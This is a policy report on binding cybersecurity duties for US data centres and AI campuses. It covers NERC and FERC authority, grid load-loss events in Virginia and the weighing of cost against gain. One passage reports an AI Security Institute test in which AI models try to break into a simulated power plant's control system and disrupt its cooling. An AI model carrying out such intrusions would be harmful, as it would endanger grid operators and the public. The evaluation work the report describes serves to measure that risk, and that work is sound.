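# Binding cybersecurity obligations for data centres and AI computing facilities outside the utility sector

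## What a binding security obligation is and whom it would bind

A company that runs part of North America's high-voltage grid must protect its control-room computers to security standards that the federal government can enforce. A data centre is a dedicated building or campus that houses computers and their power, cooling and security systems. It can draw as much electricity as a city, but in the United States its operator generally has no comparable security duty. Britain, the European Union and others have begun to regulate data centres as essential services.

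The city comparison is fairly exact. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by Epoch AI, a research group that studies satellite images and permits, lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site in November 2026. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The capacity figures are estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five. A site may not always use its full capacity, but the figures also leave out cooling. With the multiplier of about 1.2 that Epoch AI applies to companies such as Amazon, New Carlisle's peak demand is roughly 1,240 MW.

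The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, which is the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US agency, decides whether to approve them. Once approved, a standard is mandatory in the United States, and either NERC or FERC can enforce it (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The regulatory definition of a reliability standard includes cybersecurity protection, according to a note by the law firm Willkie, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). The standards on cyber and physical security are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection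 Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a new version of one of them. The CIP standards apply to registered entities, the companies on NERC's compliance registry, and each company must meet the standards for the functions that the registry lists for it.

Data centre operators were not on that registry in spring 2026, when a NERC document about a forthcoming industry alert described them as "currently not registered" (NERC, 2026). However, an operator with a large grid-connected power plant on its site may have to register as a generator for that plant. *Key Cybersecurity, Privacy, and National Security Considerations for Data Centers in 2025* (2025), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, shows that other laws also bind data centres. Privacy statutes require safeguards for personal data, state laws require notice of breaches, and public companies must disclose a cyber incident within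 four business days of judging it material to investors. But these laws protect people's records and keep investors informed, so a company could probably obey all of them while securing the electrical controls of a gigawatt campus with only a single password.

### Inside a large computing facility

An AI computing facility is a data centre used mainly to train or run AI models. Its computers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one common Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, and chillers then expel it outdoors.

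Developers power these sites from the grid, from on-site gas turbines, or from both, and install diesel generators for outages. Plans for one Anthropic site include 238 such generators. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced campuses above 100 MW. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts, and their developers plan to build and run their own off-grid supply.

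A second set of computers controls the building's physical equipment. They open breakers, start generators, regulate pumps and unlock doors. Engineers call such systems operational technology. Simonovich and Beato, in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, warn that misuse of the on-site power plant, backup supply, cooling or door system could affect the stability of both the data centre and the grid. (Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the engineering point is modest.) In this report, "grid-facing systems" are those whose failure or misuse could change how much power a site draws.

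An operator has to secure both the computing network and the equipment that runs the building. The network holds customers' data and, at an AI site, model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The building equipment holds little worth stealing, but an intruder who reached the cooling controls could halt the computing without accessing a server.

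### The companies at one site

Different companies often control different parts of a facility. In colocation, for example, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants install their own computers. The usual division is roughly as follows.

| Party | What it typically controls |
|---|---|
| Landlord | The land and buildings, and often the electrical and cooling plant |
| Facility operator | The daily running of that plant and of the door systems |
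| Cloud provider | The servers and network, and the software that shares them among customers |
| AI developer | The models, the training data and the accounts that can reach the weights |
| Electricity supplier | The line and substation, or a power plant on the site |

One company may fill several of these roles, and the arrangement varies from site to site. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building a campus that OpenAI uses. The campus is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, which Quartz (2026) describes as a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists owners and users separately, with SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 facility and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's researchers write that they often do not know for sure who is using the computers in a finished data centre.

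A security duty has to fall on a named party, and that party has to control the thing it must protect. NERC's industry guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) defines a "large load entity" as any company that owns, designs or operates a large facility. NERC's draft rules of August 2026 are narrower. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a summary by an employee of the utility CenterPoint Energy, quotes separate definitions for the company that "owns and maintains" a site and the company that "operates" it. An AI developer that rents servers in someone else's building seems to be neither. A tenant that runs an entire building is a harder case, since "operates" could refer to the building's power and cooling equipment or to the computers. A security duty that used these definitions would fairly clearly cover the chillers and breakers, but it might well not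 cover the accounts that can reach the model weights.

### Binding and voluntary requirements

A binding obligation is a duty that a public authority can enforce with a sanction. The same sentence may be law in one document and advice in another, so the wording of a requirement does not show whether it is binding.

Multi-factor authentication illustrates the difference. It requires a user to give a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a physical key. Suppose an equipment supplier's technician wants to log in from home to adjust a machine's settings.

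If the machine is an important grid control system, the login falls under a CIP standard. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation by a compliance manager at NERC's regional body for Texas, describes how the login must work. The technician first connects to an intermediate system between the outside network and the controls. The connection must be encrypted as far as that system, and the technician must pass multi-factor authentication. The utility must also be able to see which suppliers' sessions are active and to disable them. A utility that admits the technician on a password alone has violated the standard even if no attacker exploits the gap, and the regulator can penalise it.

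If the machine is a chiller at a data centre and the operator asks only for a password, the consequences depend on where the requirement comes from.

Guidance has the least force. NERC uses the physical and cyber security chapter of its guideline to urge large-load companies to assess their risks and build security controls into a facility's design. But NERC states in the same document that its guidelines "are not binding norms". The Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, is also voluntary for private companies. It lists user authentication among its desired outcomes, leaves the method to each organisation, and has no official certificate. An operator that ignores such guidance breaks no rule, although after an incident a plaintiff might cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

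Under voluntary certification, an outside examiner checks a company's security controls. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company decides which parts of its business to submit, selects controls and justifies those it leaves out, and a certification body audits the result. SOC 2 is strictly an attestation, in which an accounting firm gives a formal opinion on whether the controls that a company describes are in place. If an operator promised multi-factor authentication for its cooling controls and did not deliver it, the examiner should record the failure. The operator could then lose its certificate or have to show customers an unfavourable report, and it could lose business because many customers will not sign without one or the other. If the operator left the cooling controls outside the audit's boundary, however, the examiner would not assess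 them.

A contract term is enforceable, and a court may award damages for its breach, but it differs from a binding obligation in this report's sense in who can invoke it. A tenant may demand multi-factor authentication, audit the landlord every year and leave if the landlord fails, but it may also waive the term in return for lower rent. Terms also vary between customers. Morgan Lewis notes that an event may count as a reportable incident under one client's contract but not under another's. Insurers exert similar pressure, and some now make multi-factor authentication a condition of cover, according to *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. If an operator breaks the condition, the insurer may refuse its claim. Neither the tenant nor the insurer has much reason to bargain on behalf of the neighbours, who share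 the grid and would suffer if someone misused the site's controls.

Procurement conditions are contract terms that a government sets as a customer. For example, CSIS describes cybersecurity as voluntary for manufacturers unless they belong to the defence supply chain. A data centre company that wanted government work might likewise have to protect the technician's login or lose the contract, and it could face a fraud suit if it falsely certified that it had protected the login. The condition does not bind a company that never sells to the government, and a facility that serves only one private AI developer may lose nothing by forgoing government work.

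A standard can move from one of these categories to another. A voluntary standard becomes binding when a regulator copies it into a rule. A utility can also make such a standard a condition of connecting to its network. NERC's guideline recommends this for electrical distortion, advising utilities to write the existing technical limits into their connection requirements for large loads because those limits are not mandatory. A utility could in principle require multi-factor authentication for grid-facing systems in the same way. The data centre would then have a strong practical reason to comply, though its duty would be to the utility.

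### Scope, standard, verification and sanction

Any binding regime needs four parts. Its scope defines which companies, sites and systems it covers, and its standard defines what they must do. Verification is how the authority learns whether they have done it, for instance through audits, attestations or incident reports. The sanction is the penalty if they have not.

To cover the technician's login, the obligation would have to apply to the company that runs the chillers, and to the chiller controls as well as the office network. The standard might require multi-factor authentication specifically, or only "appropriate" access controls, which would leave room to dispute what counts as appropriate. An auditor would need login records or a demonstration, since a written policy doesn't show that the controls are in use. The penalty would have to be severe enough to influence a company that is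 spending billions of dollars on the site.

Legislators do not always supply all four. America's Water Infrastructure Act requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, review the assessment every five years, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. CSIS objects that the law sets no substantive standard for the result and does not require operators to submit the assessments, which leaves the agency little to check. Because the binding duty is to assess risks, a water company could meet it and still have no multi-factor authentication. The disclosure rule for public companies is similarly limited. It obliges a company to report a serious incident but sets no minimum level of protection against one.

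The current plans for data centres have the same gap. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file reliability standards by the end of the year for computational loads, which are electricity demand from computing sites such as data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines. The order concerns grid stability and does not mention cybersecurity. Brinckman's summary of the August draft lists three standards, which cover connection studies and modelling, operational data and communications, and electrical protection and disturbance recording.

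The proposals passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW with a high-voltage connection (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November, and PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, filed a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

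If FERC approves the rules as Brinckman describes them, the owners and operators of many large data centres will become registered entities, with duties that NERC and FERC can enforce. The CIP standards will still not apply to them, because each standard lists the kinds of registered entity it covers and none lists the new categories. NERC would have to amend those standards or write a separate security standard, and FERC would have to approve the result. The draft definition of a site also requires a connection to the bulk power system, so a campus of any size that runs entirely on its own power would not be covered. NERC must send FERC a plan for its second round of standards by 1 March 2027. Brinckman's outline of that round includes a standard on how computing sites behave during grid disturbances and "additional technical" standards, but it does not mention security.

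## The harms a binding duty is meant to prevent

NERC's planned standards leave out both cybersecurity and off-grid campuses, and how much each gap matters depends on the harm. An intruder at a computing facility might disturb the grid, interrupt services that other organisations depend on, or steal or sabotage AI models. An intruder can do much to the grid only from a site with a large grid connection. An attack on a modest server hall can interrupt vital services if a hospital or bank relies on it, and an intruder can steal or sabotage models even at a campus that generates all its own power.

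| Harm | Facilities that matter most | Systems that a rule would need to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of the grid | Large grid-connected sites, especially those that share lines or equipment designs | Backup-power and cooling controls, electrical protection settings, software that starts and stops large computing jobs |
| Loss of computing services | Sites of any size whose customers cannot quickly move elsewhere | Cloud management software, networks, power, cooling and fire suppression |
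| Theft or sabotage of AI models | Sites of any size, on or off the grid, that train models or store their weights | Servers, storage and accounts that can reach the weights, training code or data |

A megawatt threshold works much better for protecting the grid than for the duty's other purposes. The responsible company may also differ by purpose, since the landlord often controls the breakers and the AI developer controls access to the model weights.

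### Why computing load can vanish in a fraction of a second

Servers tolerate very little variation in voltage. When a broken part or a lightning strike short-circuits a transmission line, voltage sags across the surrounding area until breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. During the sag, uninterruptible power supplies switch a data centre's computers to batteries. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business) who writes in a personal capacity, describes a switch that acts within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, or less than a sixtieth of a second. The computers keep running, but the utility abruptly loses the building's demand.

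How soon the demand comes back depends on the equipment. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, battery systems normally return the load to the grid as soon as voltage recovers. Rotary systems use a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the site back by hand. Some sites also have a control that moves them to backup power after a set number of voltage disturbances within a set time, typically three in one minute. They stay on backup power until someone reconnects them.

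That counter interacts badly with normal utility practice. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment re-energises a faulted line to test whether the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, each attempt causes another sag.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Repeated attempts to re-energise the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand, all of it at data centres, dropped off the grid, although the utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly and disconnected none of that load. Some 1,260 MW of it dropped off at the third voltage sag, about 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

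### What the loss does to the grid

Generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz) until control systems reduce their output. Voltage also rises, because the lines carry less power while the capacitor banks that support voltage under heavy load are still connected. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down. NERC judged that neither increase posed a reliability risk at that level, but warned that larger losses of demand would pose a greater risk.

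The loss of load on 22 July 2026 was two and a half times as large. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the utility that runs the Virginia network. At 7:56 am a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Breakers isolated the fault within two or three cycles, then tried to re-energise the line several times. Data centres moved 2,970 MW to backup power. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid.

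PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, or nearly 4 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. These details may change, because the waves add up to slightly more than that and PJM's lowest reading comes almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave. The sequence resembles that of 2024, but the preliminary findings attribute the transfer to the sites' ride-through (their ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance) rather than to disturbance counters.

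PJM brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. The head of a sensor company told Reuters that residents of northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and odd noises from refrigerators and air conditioners (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). The frequency spike was visible across the Eastern Interconnection, the linked network covering most of the eastern United States and Canada, according to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), an article by the chief engineer of NERC's regional body for Texas.

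Both Virginia events were reactions to equipment faults, not attacks. So was a loss of demand in February 2025, which NERC puts at 1.8 GW, according to Utility Dive. PJM gives about 1.5 GW for what is probably the same event. Cryptocurrency sites in Texas have also cut their demand sharply after transmission faults, according to Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*.

PJM has described the danger in increasingly strong terms. On the day of the July event, it reported no effect on reliability. In September, its head of system operations called this type of operation "unsustainable" (PJM (2026)). In November, when it asked FERC to approve ride-through rules, PJM (2026) wrote of "serious threats" to the grid. PJM was then arguing for its own proposal, so the measurements are a better guide to the danger than its wording.

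### A frequency estimate

A simple formula gives a sense of scale:

rise in frequency ≈ 0.1 Hz × (megawatts lost ÷ R)

Here R is the number of megawatts that moves the frequency by 0.1 Hz. NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025) gives a total of about 4,714 MW for the Eastern Interconnection. With that value, the July 2026 loss should have raised the frequency by 0.1 × 3,779 ÷ 4,714, or 0.080 Hz. PJM recorded a peak of 60.092 Hz, so the estimate is fairly close.

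The 4,714 figure is the sum of settings in grid operators' control systems, not a measurement of how the grid responds. The events imply lower values of R, about 3,200 MW in 2024 and about 4,100 MW in 2026, if the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz each time. NERC's document also gives a required minimum response of 923 MW per 0.1 Hz. If the grid had delivered only that much in July, the frequency would have reached about 60.41 Hz.

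At 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz, suddenly losing the whole New Carlisle campus, with its estimated peak of 1,240 MW, would raise the grid's frequency by about 0.03 Hz, less than the rise observed in 2024. PJM now serves around 10 GW of large computing load, and losing all of it at once would raise the frequency by about 0.24 Hz. PJM forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. At the same ratio, losing the full 40 GW would raise the frequency by nearly 1 Hz, though a straight-line estimate is probably unreliable that far from the observed events.

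A very large network can absorb a frequency disturbance because the effect is shared across it. Voltage disturbances are more local, and in July 2026 one group of data centres caused another to disconnect when it dropped off the grid. Dominion's slides put the maximum demand of the Loudoun County cluster at about 4,248 MW and that of the Prince William cluster at 2,186 MW. Savalia's Power Magazine commentary explains that so many separate buildings acted together because developers had copied reference designs from campus to campus, so the equipment reacted in the same way. A rule that treats each site separately could miss a group of medium-sized sites that behave like one very large site.

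### Whether an intruder could cause the same effect

To do this deliberately, someone would need control over the electrical equipment or the software that schedules computing work. The software matters because power demand from computing can swing even when the power supply is healthy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants FERC to impose security conditions on large loads, cites reports from engineers who train AI models that demand can change by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second when tens of thousands of chips pause together (IFP 2026). Operators sometimes run dummy calculations to smooth the load, which could waste tens of millions of dollars of energy a year at a gigawatt site.

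IFP argues that an intruder could cause such swings deliberately and repeatedly, which might strain the grid more than a single drop. It contrasts data centres with aluminium smelters, whose demand it says cannot change instantly. This somewhat overstates the difference, since a breaker can disconnect a smelter instantly too. But an AI company, unlike a smelter's owner, has a routine reason to switch its load on and off by software.

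The direct evidence is thin. A July 2025 white paper from NERC's large-loads task force includes physical and cyber security among its seven categories of risk, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. This shows that grid specialists take the possibility seriously, but it does not demonstrate the risk.

Peer-reviewed research on "load-altering" attacks has mostly modelled household devices. In 2018, Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated a coordinated takeover of high-wattage appliances and found that it could cause outages, and in the worst cases large blackouts. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick simulated such attacks in 2019 on a larger grid model that included protective equipment. They found that an attack could split the grid or force operators to cut off some customers, but that a system-wide blackout was much harder to cause. An attacker would need to compromise far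 fewer data centres than household appliances, but data centres have professional security.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested whether AI could supply the skills for an industrial intrusion. In its "Cooling Tower" test, a model must break into the control system of a simulated power plant and disrupt the cooling. IFP reports that in March 2026 the best model completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps, and no model finished. In May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven steps in three of ten attempts. Later models can probably do at least as well.

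These results show that lack of skill is a weaker barrier to attackers than it was, and data centre cooling systems use broadly similar controls. But the simulated plant is a single target, and disturbing the grid on the scale of July 2026 would take several gigawatts of load. An intruder would need access to many sites at once, to a supplier that serves many sites, or to one of the multi-gigawatt campuses now being planned. The physical effect on the grid is well documented. An attacker could plausibly trigger it at will, but no one has demonstrated this, and the risk depends heavily on how well operators separate their grid-facing systems from the internet and from one another.

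### Lost services and stolen models

Drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves against bombing. Customers who can move their work to another site can limit the damage, but companies have had few real opportunities to practise this. A duty to plan and rehearse recovery would have been more relevant to the strikes than any cybersecurity control, although moving work only helps if the other site is outside the conflict.

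Ordinary outages also tend to have causes other than intruders. Amazon traced a large outage in October 2025 to a defect in its own software for managing internet addresses. The following month, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on the derivatives exchange CME for about ten hours. Rules on testing software changes might have helped in the first case, and rules on maintenance and backup cooling in the second. Only some cybersecurity regimes include such duties. In November 2026, amid further outages, members of Congress proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

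A cybersecurity rule would apply most directly to intrusions into the building systems. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official who now works for a consultancy, raised this risk with Bloomberg Government. Such an intrusion could cause a failure like the one in Chicago, but the intruder might choose when it happened and prevent a quick repair.

It is unclear how far such a failure would spread. Banks, hospitals, pipelines and factories use cloud services, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had planned to study how a data centre failure might cascade through them, but a partial government shutdown had stopped that work as of April 2026. Without such a study, a regulator would struggle to decide which sites to cover, because a site's electricity demand is a poor guide to how much the public depends on it. An outage at a gigawatt training campus might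 mainly delay a model, whereas a much smaller site could hold the only working copy of a hospital group's records.

A facility's size is an equally poor guide to the risk of model theft or sabotage. Model weights are files, so a copy in a small rented cluster is as useful to a thief as one on the original campus. Sabotage, such as secretly altering a model during training, could also happen on servers in an ordinary building.

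### The case for compulsion and its objections

None of these harms justifies a binding duty by itself. The usual argument requires four premises: outsiders bear much of the loss, voluntary effort is inadequate, a regulator can specify and check better controls, and the gain exceeds the cost.

The July 2026 event is a good example of what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. The data centres kept computing, while power plants had to cut their output, grid operators had to control the voltage, and neighbours put up with flickering lights. Savalia points out in Power Magazine that the sites' own event logs would not have recorded a problem. An operator that loses nothing by disconnecting from the grid has little reason to pay for equipment that would keep it connected.

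An intrusion would often hurt the data centre's owner too, because an attacker who switches off the cooling also stops the owner's computers. AI developers have an even stronger motive to guard their valuable model weights. Owners will therefore spend enough to protect their own revenue, but they have no commercial reason to account for the expected losses of a hospital that depends on the site through a chain of contracts, or of other customers on the same grid. An intruder who switched a site to its generators might cost the owner little more than fuel, even if the sudden drop in demand harmed other grid customers. A government could address these wider losses without prescribing security controls, by imposing liability or charging for sudden load changes. Liability works less well if the damage could exceed what the company can pay, or if nobody can establish where the intrusion began.

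Ride-through provides the best evidence that voluntary effort falls short. NERC published its review of the 2024 event in January 2025 and asked grid companies and data centre owners to work together on the problem. Another large loss followed in February 2025, too soon for anyone to have replaced much equipment, but the far larger event of July 2026 came 18 months after the review. Wind and solar plants have a similar history. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed.

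That record does not show that data centres neglect cybersecurity, because ride-through mainly benefits other people, whereas security also protects the owner. Salute, a data-centre services company, told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in enquiries about security, and some sites now have biometric checkpoints and robot dogs. Much of this spending goes on fences and doors, and Ferrante complained that people overlook the building controls. But Salute and Ferrante's firm both sell security services, and outsiders cannot easily see how well a private company protects its chillers. This lack of information is an argument for a reporting duty, which would cost less than a full security standard and show whether such a standard was necessary.

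The claim that a regulator could do better is strongest where a problem involves several companies and none of them has all the information. A data centre cannot adjust its disturbance counter to the utility's re-energising sequence unless the utility discloses it, and neither can see the settings at the campus next door. A regulator can require all of them to share this information. It can also identify when dozens of sites depend on the same supplier for remote maintenance, which individual operators may not know.

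Savalia would rather the industry write its own ride-through settings than have a standards committee set them, and he warns that some existing equipment cannot meet a stricter requirement. A uniform rule might also encourage the uniform designs that made so many sites trip together. Results are harder to check in cybersecurity, because a weak access control may show no sign of failure until an intruder finds it, whereas grid faults test ride-through every year and meters show which sites stayed connected.

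Rulemaking is also slow. In its paper, written before FERC's July order, IFP expected no enforceable duties on computing sites until at least 2028, and estimated that AI cyber capabilities double about every five months. If both figures were right, capabilities would double nearly four times between the middle of 2026 and the start of 2028. IFP proposes attaching interim security conditions to faster grid connections. At that pace, a detailed list of controls could also be out of date by the time it took effect, which is a reason to prefer duties that require operators to keep their controls under review.

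The comparison of cost and gain is the hardest to settle. Leaving aside any benefit to the operators themselves, a rule pays for itself if

reduction in the yearly chance of a serious attack × loss to outsiders > yearly cost of the rule

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule cost $200 million a year and cut the annual chance of a serious attack by one percentage point. It would break even if the attack would have cost outsiders $20 billion. If the rule cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the break-even figure would be $200 billion. No deliberate gigawatt-scale load loss is on public record, so neither the probability nor the damage can be estimated from past cases, and a confident claim that the rule is or isn't worth its cost would be hard to defend.

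The costs would vary widely between systems. Securing remote access to cooling controls is fairly cheap, while military-grade protection for an entire campus could delay construction or push it abroad. Developers might also respond by generating their own power, which would remove the risk to the grid but leave the models and services just as exposed.

Ride-through rules would also affect the case for a security duty. They should make accidental losses smaller and rarer, but they depend on thousands of devices holding particular settings, often in software that a supplier can update remotely. Controlling who can change those settings becomes more important as the grid relies on them more.

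## The legal power to bind a facility that is not a utility

A federal agency can impose duties on a data centre only if Congress has given it that power. FERC might have it under either of two sections of the Federal Power Act, the 1935 law that divides electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. Congress did not write either section with data centres in mind. Section 215 covers reliability standards, and section 206 covers the terms on which utilities provide interstate transmission.

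### What section 215 allows

Section 215, which Congress added in 2005, gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" to approve and enforce reliability standards. FERC's regulation, eCFR's *§ 39.2 Jurisdiction and applicability*, repeats the phrase and excludes Alaska and Hawaii. The statutory definition of the bulk-power system excludes facilities used in local distribution, meaning the lower-voltage lines that serve most homes and businesses.

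A reliability standard must provide for the reliable operation of the bulk-power system, and the cybersecurity part of its definition refers to existing bulk-power facilities. Reliable operation means keeping the system within its physical limits so that a sudden disturbance does not cause instability or cascading failures. A cybersecurity incident counts as such a disturbance, but the statutory text at OMB.report limits the term to malicious or suspicious events that disrupt, or attempt to disrupt, computers and networks "essential to the reliable operation of the bulk power system".

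NERC writes the standards, but section 215(d)(5) lets FERC order it to submit one on a specific matter. In March 2014, after gunmen disabled transformers at a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to file a physical security standard. FERC used the same power in its July 2026 order on computational loads. If section 215 covers data centres, FERC could order a security standard for them without new legislation.

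### Whether a data centre is a "user"

The argument that section 215 does cover them has four premises:

1. A data centre that takes power from the high-voltage network uses that network.
2. "Users" includes companies that only consume electricity.
3. Security controls inside a data centre can count as a requirement for the grid's reliable operation.
4. The states' authority over retail customers does not exclude FERC.

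The first is hard to dispute for a campus with its own substation on a 230-kilovolt line, but it is weaker for a smaller site on a distribution line, as discussed below.

Past practice is the main argument against counting consumers as users. *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that regulators have generally treated load as an input to the reliability system rather than as something to regulate. The July order may be the first time FERC has considered registering a class of consumers. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, by the law firm Steptoe, likewise finds that duties under NERC's rules have come almost exclusively from owning or operating generation or transmission.

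FERC may still have this power even though it has not used it. Congress listed users separately from owners and operators, so the term presumably covers someone who is neither. It might cover only companies that trade power or resell it to the public, although the text contains no such limit. In a footnote to its 2025 proposal on large loads, the Department of Energy observed that FERC has never defined the limits of its authority over the bulk power system. During the same proceeding, NERC asked FERC to refer to its full authority over users, according to a summary by the compliance firm Certrec.

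Read literally, the statute would also cover every household, because households use the grid too. NERC argues that its standards need not extend as far as its authority, so it can limit duties to customers large enough to matter. That is a sensible policy, but a court might still doubt that Congress meant to give a federal agency jurisdiction over households. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. FERC would have to persuade them that its reading is the best one, and two decades of not regulating consumers would not help its case. Even so, the text probably supports FERC's jurisdiction over large sites connected directly to the transmission network.

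It is less clear which company at a shared site is the user of the grid. The landlord may hold the electricity account while a tenant's computers consume nearly all the power. When FERC ordered a standard on supply-chain security in 2016, it told NERC to place duties on the grid companies that buy equipment rather than directly on their suppliers. An AI developer that rents a few servers looks more like a party to someone else's contract than a user of the grid. A developer that leases an entire campus has a weaker argument that the law does not cover it.

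The premise about security controls is harder to defend than the case for ride-through rules, because the definition's reference to cybersecurity concerns bulk-power facilities, and a chiller is not one. FERC could reply that cybersecurity is only an example in the definition, and that the general wording covers any requirement that keeps the grid reliable. The July 2026 load loss in Virginia would support that reading. The link to reliability is strong for protection settings and backup-power controls at a gigawatt campus, much weaker for cooling controls at a 50 MW site, and absent for a customer database.

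State authority is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Section 201 of the Act reserves generation and local distribution to the states "except as otherwise provided", in the Department of Energy's paraphrase. Section 215 is one such exception, and power plants already have to meet NERC standards even though states decide where they can be built. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 16, §824o*, the section also lets states keep their authority over safety and reliability unless their action conflicts with an approved standard, and FERC must rule on an alleged conflict within 90 days. A state could therefore regulate a data centre's electricity service while NERC regulated the security of its grid-facing systems.

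### Conditions on transmission service

Section 206 gives FERC a less direct way to bind a facility that is not a utility. A company that provides interstate transmission must file a tariff, which sets out its prices and terms of service. If FERC finds the tariff unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, it can impose replacement terms. A security requirement could be one of those terms, and a customer that refused it would not get the service.

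However, the data centre is usually not the transmission customer. A site in northern Virginia might buy its electricity at retail from Dominion, which in turn takes transmission service under PJM's tariff. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which concerns PJM, therefore discusses conditions for customers who take service "on behalf of large loads". The data centre is the transmission customer only if state law or a utility's voluntary offer allows it to buy transmission separately. Otherwise, a security condition would have to pass from PJM's tariff into an agreement with the utility, and then into the utility's contract with the data centre. The states regulate that last contract because it is a retail arrangement.

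In the PJM order, FERC already considered detailed technical conditions. It was concerned that the tariff did not require hourly demand forecasts, live operating data or ride-through, and that PJM had no assured way to disconnect a large load remotely. It suggested that the customer should pay for the disconnection equipment. FERC proposed putting these terms into a standard service agreement because PJM might otherwise be unable to enforce them.

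None of these conditions is a security duty, but remote disconnection creates a need for one. Anyone who gained control of the switch could cut off a gigawatt of demand, so equipment meant to protect the grid in an emergency would also be a target. A requirement to secure the switch could easily be added to the requirement to install it. The Institute for Progress would impose its wider security conditions in the same way.

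FERC's authority over tariffs extends to practices that directly affect transmission service or its price. A condition that prevents a sudden loss of load is obviously connected to transmission, unlike one that protects customer records or model weights.

Tariff conditions also miss many of the sites that a reliability standard could cover. FERC's suggested definition of a large load includes only new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. FERC also did not want to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so new terms would probably not apply to most of the data centres that dropped off the grid in July 2026. FERC sent orders to six grid operators, but not to the one that runs most of the Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority over rates. Section 215 does apply in Texas, so a reliability standard could cover OpenAI's campus in Abilene,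 while a section 206 condition could not.

### The dispute over large-load connections

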